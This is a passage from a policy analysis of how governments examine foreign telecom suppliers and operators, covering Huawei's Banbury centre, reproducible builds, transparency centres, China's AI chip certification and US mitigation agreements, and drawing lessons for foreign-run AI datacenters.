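A dedicated centre takes a lot of effort to examine one supplier. In its analysis of the May 2020 American sanctions, the NCSC noted that Huawei was the only supplier it had agreed such a tailored strategy with. A laboratory can examine products from many suppliers because it applies the same published tests to all of them. The supplier usually chooses the laboratory and pays its fees.

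An accreditation body inspects laboratories to keep them honest and competent, and approves them for particular tests. For example, the *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, lists the security tests that the company NCC Group may perform, the version of each procedure and the locations where it may perform them. A government that relies on an accredited laboratory should therefore check that the accreditation covers the test it needs.

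The mobile industry has its own Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, runs it using tests written by 3GPP, the group that sets mobile standards. Auditors first examine how a supplier designs products, controls changes to its code and fixes flaws. A laboratory then tests a particular version of a product. It might scan for undocumented network services, send malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes, or check that a base station encrypts traffic as the standard requires.

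These tests are good at finding common mistakes, and they let an operator compare suppliers. They do not cover how the operator later sets up its network or who can log in to it. They are also poorly suited to finding a deliberate backdoor, because its author can read the published tests.

Germany has built a national certificate on the same tests, and its telecom law requires certification for critical components in 5G networks. Separately, the law requires a supplier to declare that it is trustworthy, and the interior ministry can prohibit its components if, for example, a foreign government controls the supplier. A Huawei component could therefore be banned even if it passed every laboratory test.

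Canada combined testing with limits on where equipment could go. Its signals intelligence agency began a security review programme in 2013 that kept Huawei and other designated suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of mobile networks. Independent laboratories had to test these suppliers' equipment before operators could use it in less sensitive parts. The programme also restricted managed service contracts. Non-disclosure agreements limited what the agency could say about the results, so outsiders had much less information for judging the programme than they did in Britain.

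India requires testing and certification before companies can sell many kinds of telecom equipment. One set of tests covers electrical safety, interference with other devices and compatibility with Indian networks. A separate scheme covers security, using Indian requirements that draw heavily on 3GPP's. As in Germany, the government decides separately whether a supplier is a "trusted source".

A host could have laboratories test the servers, network switches and cooling controls in an AI datacenter, because these are ordinary products that an inspector can remove. Certifying the whole site is harder. Cloud companies already hire auditors to check things like staff access and record-keeping against general security standards. But the company chooses the auditor, and the audits mostly reassure its customers that it follows its own procedures. A host that suspects the operator would need to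 choose the auditor itself and add tests for what it wants to verify, such as whether the machines run only declared work.

### The supplier's own premises

At a transparency centre, a supplier lets approved visitors inspect its products under rules the supplier sets. Microsoft has offered governments access to its source code since 2003, and later opened centres in several countries for closer inspection. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018. Huawei opened one in Brussels in 2019, where customers and independent testers could examine its products.

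Visitors can usually read source code and technical documents and question the supplier's engineers. Kaspersky also lets them inspect its updates and the rules its software uses to detect threats. It also lets them have the software rebuilt from the source code and compare the result with the version that customers install, which is a more useful check than reading code alone. Microsoft lets visitors use some analysis tools.

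Visitors generally can't copy the code, take it away or change it. These rules protect the supplier, since a stolen copy would help competitors and criminals, but they also prevent visitors from spending several months testing the code with their own equipment. The products contain millions of lines of code, so a team that stays for a week can read only a small part. The supplier can also see which files visitors ask for, and may learn from this what worries them.

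A transparency centre is therefore most useful to a government that has a specific question, such as how a product checks that an update is genuine. The government has no one on site between visits to follow up a suspicious result or examine the next version. The centre also does not change the supplier's legal position. In 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software, largely because of Russia's power over the company, even though Kaspersky had run transparency centres for years.

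An AI company could offer a similar transparency centre for a datacenter, where visitors might read the software that controls administrators' access or watch engineers rebuild it. Model weights are less suitable to inspect this way, because a visitor would learn very little from reading billions of numbers and the company would worry about theft. A host that accepts a transparency centre should at least ask to choose which code to inspect at short notice, and to return whenever the software changes.

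### China's assessment of AI chips

On 26 May 2026, two Chinese state evaluation centres published China's first list of AI chips to pass its security and reliability assessment. The list includes nine chips from seven Chinese makers, among them Huawei's Ascend 910 and two Alibaba chips (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*). The certificates last three years and help the chips enter critical sectors. *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (DIGITIMES, 2026) links the list to a government policy of buying Chinese technology, which earlier focused on replacing American processors and databases in government systems.

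According to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), the centres evaluate the companies as well as their products, on criteria that include core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability. They consider a product's whole life, from design and manufacturing to supply and maintenance. A host could usefully evaluate the makers as well, because a secure chip is of limited use if its maker can no longer supply repairs or updates.

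The list is much less useful as evidence that a particular chip is safe. It serves industrial policy as well as security policy, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each influenced the result. A chip may also be missing because its maker didn't submit it, not because it failed. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chipmakers, is absent, but Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* cites an anonymous source as saying that companies can choose whether to submit their products.

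A foreign host offered a datacenter full of Huawei chips has reason to doubt a Chinese certificate for them, because it comes from the government whose influence over Huawei worries the host. An American certificate for American chips has the same problem. Either certificate may still be reasonable evidence about ordinary mistakes, since both governments want reliable chips for themselves.

Most middle powers can't copy China's approach in full, because they have no domestic AI chips to favour. They could still run their own state assessment and make foreign operators pass it before selling services to ministries. Each country would need a market large enough to make the assessment worthwhile for foreign operators, or would have to join with other countries that want the same checks.

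### Decisions for an AI datacenter

The British centre, a laboratory and a transparency centre give the supplier different amounts of control.

| Decision | Huawei's centre in Banbury | Accredited laboratory | Supplier's transparency centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Huawei | Usually the supplier | The supplier pays for the centre, and visitors pay their own staff |
| Who employs the examiners | Huawei, after British vetting | The laboratory | The visiting government or company |
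| Who sets the programme | The NCSC, after consulting the centre and phone companies | Mainly the body that writes the standard | Visitors, within the supplier's rules |
| Who may publish | The Oversight Board, with GCHQ deciding disputes | Usually the supplier or certifying authority | Visitors, subject to any confidentiality agreement |

The British experience suggests that a host can let the operator fund the examination, provided the operator can't cut the funding after a bad result. Huawei agreed a budget with the centre each year and renewed the authority of the centre's head by letter, which gave the company regular chances to cause delay. A host could instead make several years of fixed payments a condition of the site's permit. The operator would pay the government, which would then pay the examiners, including any bonuses.

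The cost should be manageable. If each examiner cost $250,000 a year, including premises and equipment, a centre with 40 examiners would cost $10 million a year, while the chips in a large AI datacenter can cost billions. Hiring 40 people with the right skills would probably be more difficult, especially in a small country where AI companies compete for the same people. A host might have to start with five or ten examiners and send routine testing to laboratories.

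It is harder for the host to employ the examiners itself than to pay for them. The examiners in Banbury had access to Huawei's code and engineers partly because they worked for Huawei. An AI company may likewise be more willing to show its code to its own employees, even ones the host has vetted, than to foreign officials. American export rules can restrict what an American company shows to foreign nationals, so the company might need its government's permission under either arrangement. If the host accepts examiners employed by the operator, it should control their vetting, pay and dismissal, and give them a direct way to report interference.

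The British centre also had the advantage of dealing with the company that designed the products. The operator of an AI datacenter may know little about the inner workings of chips it bought from Nvidia and may have no right to share what it does know, so the host would need a separate agreement with the chipmaker. If the chipmaker refuses, the examiners can still test the chips from outside and review the operator's own software, but the host should not describe this as a full examination of the site.

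Several middle powers could share some of the work. In 2014 HCSEC had two arrangements to evaluate equipment for other countries, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. Huawei had to approve them, and so did the British government, because the same staff evaluated equipment for Britain. Countries that host the same AI company could run a joint centre to examine the software and chips its sites have in common, much as HCSEC evaluated Huawei's products. Each country would still need a few people of its own to check how the company had set up the local site and who had access to it.

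The host's security agency should decide what the examiners look at, and the permit should prevent later contracts from overriding its decisions. The permit should also set deadlines for delivering code and equipment, with a penalty for missing them, since HCSEC, the British centre, was still receiving hardware late after years of audits. HCSEC's two-year cycle would be too slow for much of a datacenter's software, which may change every week. The examiners could check administrators' access and the update system after every major change, and slower-changing equipment less often.

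In Britain, phone companies helped set the priorities because they knew what they had installed and planned to buy. A country that hosts a foreign-run datacenter could instead ask the site's largest domestic users, such as a health ministry or a bank, to advise the security agency on which services they most need to protect.

The host should also settle the right to publish before the site opens, while the operator still needs its permit. Examiners have good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret, but they can publish a yearly verdict without revealing it. The British Board published its full analysis without a confidential annex, and its criticism of Huawei carried more weight because Huawei executives had approved it. An AI operator could sit on a similar board and have the right to add its own response, but it should not have a veto. The permit should also set a publication date, so that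 a missing report will be obvious.

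## Reviewing source code and matching it to the software in use

No team can closely read all the code in a large network product, so examiners usually start with the parts an outsider can reach, such as the code that handles incoming messages, checks passwords or accepts updates.

Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a space that holds 100 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, an attacker can send 500 characters, and the extra 400 will overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. A skilled attacker can choose those characters so that the machine runs them as instructions. Forgetting to check the length is a very common mistake, and a reviewer who knows the pattern can look for it wherever the program copies data.

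Reviewers use software for much of the search for flaws. By the end of 2014, the Banbury centre (HCSEC) had built its own tools for Huawei's products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. Some used taint analysis, which follows data from an outside source through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. Others used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an algebraic unknown and works out which values would lead the program to a particular line. Another tool searched for repeats of known flaws. Tools like these raise false alarms and miss many errors in a program's logic, so a person has to judge the results and often attack the running equipment to confirm them.

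The examiner then reports the flaw, and the supplier changes the code. The examiner checks the change because a repair can introduce a new flaw.

### Why the reviewed code may not be the code in use

Examiners read source code, but the machine runs a binary, which a tool called a compiler translates from source code and the supplier ships. The binary may not match the code the examiners read. The mismatch can be accidental, for instance if someone sends them last month's version, or deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out that Huawei could give the British government a clean version to review and put a backdoored one in its equipment.

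Even the supplier may not know that the software it ships differs from its source code. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages other companies' networks. The hackers' program waited for SolarWinds to build its product, swapped in an altered source file, and put the original back afterwards, so an examiner who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. Thousands of customers installed the altered software.

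To check that the source code matches the software in use, examiners can build the binary themselves and compare it with the one in use. This works well only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same binary. Examiners compare large files by calculating a hash of each, a short value that acts as a fingerprint. With the hash functions used in practice, it is extremely hard to find two different files with the same hash.

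A toy example shows how easily an attempt to match source code to a binary can fail. A program has one line of source code, which converts two hours into minutes by multiplying 2 by 60. An imaginary compiler writes 10 for "load the next number" and 20 for "multiply", then adds the time of day to the end of the file. At 9:00 it produces the binary 10, 2, 10, 60, 20, 900. A simple hash multiplies the first number by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adds up the results.

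| Build | Binary | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, at 9:00 | 10, 2, 10, 60, 20, 900 | 5,784 |
| Examiner, at 9:01 | 10, 2, 10, 60, 20, 901 | 5,790 |
| Examiner, at 9:00, with the compiler set to do the multiplication in advance | 10, 120, 900 | 2,950 |
| Supplier, with the time stamp turned off | 10, 2, 10, 60, 20 | 384 |
| Examiner, with the time stamp turned off | 10, 2, 10, 60, 20 | 384 |
| Someone who has tampered with the program, with the time stamp turned off | 10, 2, 10, 61, 20 | 388 |

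The first three binaries all give the right answer of 120 minutes, but no two of their hashes match. The examiner can't tell from the hashes whether the cause is a clock, a compiler setting or an attack. Once both sides turn off the time stamp and use the same settings, the hashes of the untampered programs match and the hash of the tampered one differs. In real software, the order in which the compiler reads files or the name of their folder can also change the binary.

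HCSEC aimed for a slightly weaker standard, which it called binary equivalence. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) defined this as building a binary that is equivalent, but not necessarily identical, to Huawei's official release. In the toy example, an examiner could accept the second build after establishing that only the clock had changed. That takes a minute for one small file, but for a product with thousands of files, someone has to explain every difference and do it again after each update.

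A match doesn't show that the software is secure, because a repeatable build reproduces the programmer's mistakes. It also doesn't rule out a corrupt compiler. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in the source code of the programs or the compiler. If the supplier and the examiner both use that compiler, their hashes will match despite the backdoor. The examiner therefore needs a trustworthy copy of the build tools as well as the source code.

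### Huawei's incomplete code and unrepeatable builds

HCSEC first tried to match Huawei's code to its binaries in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the part of the code that covered features British phone companies had bought. In May 2016, while the centre still had only part of the code, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that its early work on binary equivalence "shows promise". Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017, according to the Board. The examiners therefore worked from incomplete code for about six years.

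Huawei resent all its code packages during 2017, ahead of schedule, each with more code than before. Its engineers then tried to make repeatable builds of four products from different parts of the business and ran into the same kinds of engineering problem in all four. After a great deal of work by both sides, HCSEC could rebuild one product to match the commercial release. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) forecast that the other three would follow within months and that every product would have a repeatable build by mid-2020.

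A year later the plan had stalled. British phone companies could not install the one successful build, which was for a piece of broadband equipment, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished checking them.

The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to how Huawei built its software. Huawei used virtual machines (simulated computers) that often contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some compilers were long out of support, and some produced different results depending on settings elsewhere on the machine. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. HCSEC and the NCSC decided it was better for Huawei to redesign the whole process than to keep repairing it one product at a time.

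By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. This was an achievement because it showed that the examiners had inspected software that phone companies were using. But according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, each match was still a "bespoke project" for Britain, outside Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue doing this.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei also met the standard for eight builds in 2020. At most 16 different builds therefore met it over the two years, few compared with the 66 product evaluations that the centre completed in that time. Huawei promised that from December 2020 every official release of its network products sold in Britain would have binary equivalence. The Board's last published report covers the period up to that month, so there is no public record of whether Huawei kept the promise.

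Part of the difficulty was that Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019. Huawei said they all came from a single global product line, but it modified them with such large updates that HCSEC had to examine each one separately. The NCSC had no evidence for Huawei's claim, so HCSEC couldn't rely on reviews of the product in other countries.

### What the reviewers found

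The clearest example of poor engineering was in the software for Huawei's 4G base station. In 2018 HCSEC compared two major versions of it, the later of which was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements. The examiners looked for OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt network connections. A well-run product has one current copy, so that the supplier can fix a flaw in one place. The earlier version had 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. It also had smaller fragments, and files that Huawei had altered, throughout the code.

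The later version was a large improvement, with six full copies and 17 partial ones. But the fragments and altered files remained, and the software still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

HCSEC also checked whether Huawei's programmers followed the company's rules for copying data in memory. The rules required "safe" functions, which check that the data will fit. The examiners counted direct calls to safe and unsafe copying functions in the binary for a circuit board that handles messages from untrusted sources.

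| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Assembling formatted text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call isn't necessarily a flaw, because the programmer may have checked the length somewhere else. More worryingly, some lines of the source code redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it ran the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched only for function names would have missed these unsafe calls. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it. Examining the binary helps reveal such substitutions, because it contains the function that the compiler actually used.

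Old components were a more expensive problem. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran another company's operating system, whose mainstream support was due to end in 2020, although Huawei had promised to support some of the boards for longer. All programs in this operating system shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. The NCSC found the problem during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. Work to replace or update the boards didn't begin until 18 months later.

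Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which took them off the list without repairing them. That left 25% for 2021. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress remarkable during a pandemic, since engineers often had to visit the boards in person. The timeline also shows how long a known problem can stay in a national network even when everyone agrees to fix it.

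HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. The number rose significantly in 2019, though the Board didn't publish a figure. The NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's greater effectiveness and to a few especially badly written components, and did not think that Huawei's products had become worse. The count is a poor measure of a supplier's quality, because better examiners find more flaws in the same code. The kinds of flaw are more informative about quality. Year after year, the centre found default passwords, weak encryption and unprotected memory, mistakes that a competent developer should catch before release.

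In 2019 HCSEC found a vulnerability so serious that the centre might delay giving Huawei the full details until British organisations had assessed and reduced the danger. Normally it told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board described the flaw's impact as of national significance but did not identify the flaw. The Board also described critical flaws that HCSEC found in fixed broadband equipment that year. Those flaws forced phone companies to take "extraordinary action", and this may well be the same case.

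Huawei patched the broadband flaws on time, but the repair added a command that turned off the equipment's backup protections. The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the affected code completely, but Huawei rewrote only part of it. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all of these flaws, and the NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

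The Oversight Board was slow to reflect these problems in its conclusions. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated the Board's conclusion from 2015 and 2016 that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", even though the Board had already reported both the incomplete code and the failure to produce repeatable builds. Either problem meant that the centre could not be sure it was examining the software in use.

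The HCSEC Oversight Board changed its verdict in July 2018, offering "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. Its main reasons were that the source code had not been matched to the binaries and that the third-party software was about to lose support. It gave the same verdict in 2019 and 2020, by which time it had much more evidence of poor code.

Even that limited assurance applied mainly to equipment already in Britain. HCSEC had studied this equipment for years and understood its defects fairly well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei exactly what to fix if necessary. The NCSC had no such knowledge of future products, and it couldn't assume they would resemble the old ones because Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another.

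The Board reported in both 2019 and 2020 that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and it blamed basic engineering failures. That judgment covers only the flaws that HCSEC found, so it can't settle whether the examiners missed hidden functions. But any capable attacker could exploit the known flaws, and there were so many that a government seeking access to Huawei's equipment would have had little need to plant a backdoor.

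In 2016 HCSEC sent Huawei a report on many of the build problems, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the Board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei's plan was mostly a general security analysis and a description of how its development process was supposed to work. The NCSC and the phone companies found it unacceptable and gave Huawei four more weeks, but saw no real progress.

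Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years changing how the whole company developed software. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but described it as a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly a best-case estimate.

After the programme's first full year, the HCSEC Oversight Board still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable account of how Huawei would divide the money. Huawei's 5G products were somewhat better than its 4G ones, but the NCSC suspected that the company was mainly fixing the problems British examiners complained about. One product that had been through the programme turned out to have serious vulnerabilities.

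The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 verdict was more mixed. The Board found that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported during 2020, but that there had been "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Its conclusions no longer contained the phrase "limited assurance". The NCSC expected to offer better assurance in future, mainly because a new telecom security law would raise standards for all suppliers. The five-year programme was due to end in 2023, two years after the Board's last published report, so the Board never gave a public verdict on the result.

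### Whether the centre succeeded

The NCSC took the discovery of so many defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. A good deal supports this view. Without HCSEC, the phone companies would have been running the same software unaware of many of its flaws. HCSEC's work led to patches, the replacement of old circuit boards and fewer duplicate components. It also led the Board to publish conclusions that were very damaging to Huawei.

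The British government wanted HCSEC to help Huawei improve its engineering as well as find flaws. This was one of the Board's standing objectives, but the record on it is poor. The British authorities first demanded proper control of Huawei's code and build tools in 2010, and eight years later examiners found the same weaknesses across the company's products. The flaws that HCSEC reported in 2020 were repaired, but more of the same kind kept appearing.

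The second result seems to follow from the centre's limited power. Code review was a good way to learn about Huawei's engineering but a weak way to change it. HCSEC could examine anything Huawei sold in Britain, but Huawei's development teams worked in China for customers worldwide, and the Board had no formal authority over the $2 billion programme. The Board could refuse to give a good verdict, which probably helped to secure the promise of money. But a bad verdict carried no automatic penalty, and the phone companies could not quickly replace equipment they had already installed.

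A serious gap in the evidence is that Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, so nobody can tell from these reports how much worse Huawei's software was than theirs. The NCSC judged Huawei against good industry practice, which other suppliers may not have met either. The Board also helped to run the arrangement it was assessing, although its increasingly severe criticism makes it hard to argue that it was protecting Huawei.

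### Matching code in an AI datacenter

In an AI datacenter, the most useful code for a host to review is the software that controls access: the control plane, the programs that separate customers from one another, and the system that installs updates. Unlike model weights, these are ordinary programs, and examiners could review them much as HCSEC reviewed Huawei's.

The missing code at Banbury suggests that the host should ask for a rebuild before the site opens. Its examiners could build the control software from source code on their own machines and compare the hashes with those of the binaries the operator plans to install. A failed match would quickly expose missing files. In Britain, it took from 2011 to 2017 to get the complete code, and phone companies kept buying and installing the equipment during that time.

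Speed is a bigger problem for datacenters than it was for telecom equipment. The British rules allowed Huawei 30 days to deliver source code that HCSEC requested. If a datacenter's software changes every week, code that arrives after 30 days is four versions old. The host would need continuous access to the operator's code and an automatic rebuild after every change, so that reviewers could concentrate on the changes. Large cloud companies already build their software automatically, which should make this easier than it was at Huawei, but an automatic build doesn't necessarily produce the same output from the same code every time.

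The host should also ask whether the operator runs the same software at its other sites. If so, several countries can share one review, and the operator would find it harder to give one of them a special version unnoticed. If the operator makes local changes, each country's examiners have to check them separately, as HCSEC did with the five base station versions.

An operator could show examiners a file with a matching hash and run a different one. To know what a machine is running, the examiners need to take the binary from the live machine themselves or get a signed report from the chip about what it has loaded.

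### How AI changes the cost

A test tries a program on some inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For the program that copies messages into a space of 100 characters, a proof could show that no message, however long, makes it write past the hundredth character. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Engineers have known how to do this for decades, but the labour made it impractical for most software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 10,000 lines of code, but proving it correct took 20 person-years. That would have occupied all 39 people at HCSEC for about six months.

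AI models can now write machine-checked proofs, which should make this work much cheaper. For example, a model could try to prove that no incoming message can make a program crash with a memory error. If the program had such a bug, the proof would fail until somebody fixed it.

HCSEC repeatedly found memory errors in Huawei's products, so this kind of proof would have been useful in Banbury. A host could require the operator to write proofs and supply them with its code. The host's examiners would then run the checker and confirm that each proof covers the property they care about.

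Machine-checkable proofs are especially useful to a middle power, whose examiners may have to use an American AI model to review an American company's software. If the model only reports that it found no flaws, the examiners have to trust it, but they can check a proof without trusting the model or the company that made it. They still have to trust the program that checks the proof, which is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly.

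Proofs about software are easiest to write for small programs that do one thing at a time, while a datacenter's control software does thousands of things at once. A program with no memory errors can also still contain a command that lets an administrator copy a customer's files. To rule that out, someone has to specify who may read which files and under what conditions, and then prove that the software enforces those rules. Writing these rules requires knowledge of the site and the host's concerns, so it will probably remain skilled human work for longer than writing the proof. If the proof is about source code, the examiners also have to show that the binary came from that code.

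AI should also reduce the tedious work of matching binaries, which HCSEC and Huawei's engineers spent years doing by hand. A model could look for the time stamps and compiler settings that make two builds differ, propose changes to the build process and explain the remaining differences for a person to check.

The savings are smaller once somebody has found a flaw. Anyone may repair open-source software, but only Huawei could change its own code, and engineers then had to update or replace equipment across the country. Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, so an 18-month wait before repairs begin is more dangerous than it was in 2018. A host that invests in faster review should expect to find more flaws, and should agree repair deadlines with the operator beforehand.

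Finally, the examiners need somewhere to run the AI. Sending an operator's confidential code to an outside AI service would create a new way for it to leak, so the operator would have good reason to refuse. The host would probably have to run a model on its own computers inside the secure building, which adds to the cost of the centre but keeps the code on site.

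## Binding the supplier or operator by a mitigation agreement

Britain's Oversight Board could criticise Huawei in public but could not penalise it. The United States relied more on contracts, letting foreign-owned phone companies operate only if they first signed a mitigation agreement, and it could punish them for breaking it. These companies ran networks inside the country, so their agreements are a closer precedent for a foreign-run datacenter than Britain's examination of Huawei's equipment.

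### Team Telecom and CFIUS

A phone company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, to carry traffic between the United States and other countries. When the company has foreign owners, the FCC asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. According to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), the regulator has deferred to such officials on security for more than 20 years but makes the final decision itself. It can make a company's permission depend on keeping an agreement with Team Telecom.

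The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The president can block a purchase if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security (WilmerHale, 2003). CFIUS can instead let the purchase go ahead under an agreement. Unlike Team Telecom, it can fine a company for breaking that agreement.

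Both groups usually negotiate before the company gets its approval, when the government's bargaining position is strongest. A host country is in a similarly strong position before it grants a datacenter its building permit and grid connection.

### The main clauses

Much of the American practice goes back to Global Crossing, whose fibre-optic network connected 27 countries. The company went bankrupt in 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, ultimately owned by Singapore's government, agreed to buy a majority stake. In 2003 the buyer and Global Crossing signed an agreement with the FBI and the three departments. Fierce Network describes the agreement as a model for later deals. In the text published by Law Insider, the parties also ask the FCC to make compliance a condition of the sale, which put the company's licences at risk if it broke the agreement.

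Global Crossing had to keep a network control room in the United States that officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice, according to Boing Boing (2013). Officials can easily check this requirement by visiting. They would see who was on duty, but would need the system's access records to find out whether someone abroad could also control the network.

Mitigation agreements often require the company to store American customers' records in the United States. Storage location is a poor measure of protection, because someone abroad may be able to read the records over a network. China Telecom's American subsidiary later argued that records can be "kept" in one place while "available" in others. A letter of assurance (a shorter form of agreement) from the cable company GCX (2020) avoids this problem by defining access as "the ability to physically or logically" obtain non-public information.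 Under this definition, an employee in another country with a working password has access even if she never logs in, and a tester can check for this by trying the password.

Some clauses specify who handles sensitive work and who oversees compliance. At Global Crossing, screened US citizens handled American surveillance requests and sometimes could not discuss the work even with their employer. The head of security reported to a special committee of the board. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the phone company Sprint in 2013, the terms required an independent director to oversee compliance and serve as the government's contact, according to eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC*. A person inside the company can notice things that a visiting official would miss, but the company still pays that person, as Huawei paid the examiners in Banbury.

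The Sprint terms also gave the government power over equipment. If Sprint took control of Clearwire, a smaller wireless company, officials could order Sprint to remove certain equipment by the end of 2016. eWeek identifies the equipment as Huawei's. The Next Web's *WSJ* (2013) reported that officials could also veto Sprint's new suppliers. Inspectors can enforce such clauses by comparing the machines on site with an approved list, though this check does not cover software updates.

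CFIUS agreements may require the company to pay for an outside auditor whom officials approve. Companies also certify information themselves. GCX, for example, certified that everything it had told the reviewing agencies was true, under a law that makes lying to the federal government a crime. Executives who could be prosecuted for a false statement have a good reason to check the facts before they sign, but prosecutors can act only if someone discovers that the statement is false.

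### China Telecom's letter of 2007

From the early 2000s, China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, had permission to carry international traffic. In July 2007 it signed a three-page letter of assurance with five main promises, and the FCC made the company's permission conditional on keeping them. In 2021 the FCC found that the company had broken two of the five.

| Promise | FCC's finding | Where a breach might show |
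|---|---|---|
| Make American customers' records available in the US when American law requires it | No breach cited | A request that the company fails to meet |
| Take "all practicable measures" against unauthorised access to records and communications | Breached | The company's policies and access logs |
| Give foreign governments no records or communications without American consent | No breach cited | Mostly inside the company |
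| Keep a contact in the US for wiretap orders and similar demands | No breach cited | A call to the contact |
| Tell the security agencies about important changes and any filings with the FCC | Breached | The FCC's own files |

The promise to take "all practicable measures" was too vague to test. In June 2018 officials asked China Telecom Americas for copies of its cybersecurity policies. The company sent them 176 days later, after several reminders. It finished the first version of its full information security policy that December, more than 11 years after signing the letter. The company said it had followed separate written policies before then, but the FCC found no proof of when they had taken effect.

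In March 2019 officials asked for the logs of foreign affiliates' access to American customers' records. The company replied that providing them would take "significant manpower and time" because the information was spread over several servers. The FCC concluded that the company had failed to maintain the logs, although an agreement with its parent company called for them. Without complete logs, officials had little chance of finding out whether anyone in China had read the records.

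The other breach was much easier to find. In 2010 the company applied to the FCC for two signalling codes without telling the security agencies. These codes work as addresses for routing international calls. The FCC had both applications in its files, but the agencies seem not to have raised the matter until 2019.

China Telecom Americas called these applications trivial paperwork. It also argued that the 2007 letter left the choice of security measures to the company and never mentioned a written policy. The FCC rejected both arguments, but the complaint about vagueness is partly fair. Officials could have asked for a written policy and a year of access logs in 2007 and checked for them in 2008.

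The letter also had no specific clause on internet routing, which outsiders can partly observe. Traffic from Philadelphia to Los Angeles should normally stay inside the United States, and a customer can trace its path with a simple network tool. The security agencies complained that China Telecom Americas had known for nearly a decade that its network was sending incorrect routes to other networks. But the FCC acknowledged that it may be impossible to tell a deliberate diversion from an accident. A clause could have avoided the question of intent by setting a deadline for correcting bad routes, whatever their cause.

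### Two visits in more than ten years

In June 2020 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how the government had supervised Chinese state-owned carriers. It found that Team Telecom had made only two site visits to China Telecom Americas since the 2007 letter, and two to ComNet, another Chinese-owned carrier, which signed an agreement in 2009. Team Telecom had no agreement to enforce with a third company, China Unicom Americas. The Senate Homeland Security Committee later described nearly twenty years of supervision as "little-to-no oversight".

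Part of the problem was that Team Telecom had no legal basis of its own. It had no fixed deadlines for its reviews and could not fine a company or cancel its permission. It could only ask the FCC to act, and the FCC did not regularly review old permissions to see whether the risks had changed.

President Trump's executive order of 4 April 2020 turned Team Telecom into a formal committee under the attorney general. It gave the committee 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a difficult case, and let it reopen existing permissions. The committee still had to go through the FCC to cancel a permission. Five days after the order, government agencies recommended cancelling China Telecom Americas' permission.

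The FCC agreed in October 2021, about 18 months later. The company had asked for at least 18 months to move its customers to other providers, but the FCC gave it 60 days. According to the Senate committee, this was the first time the FCC had revoked a carrier's permission over national security. China Unicom Americas lost its permission in 2022 and argued in court that the FCC had no power to revoke it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024).

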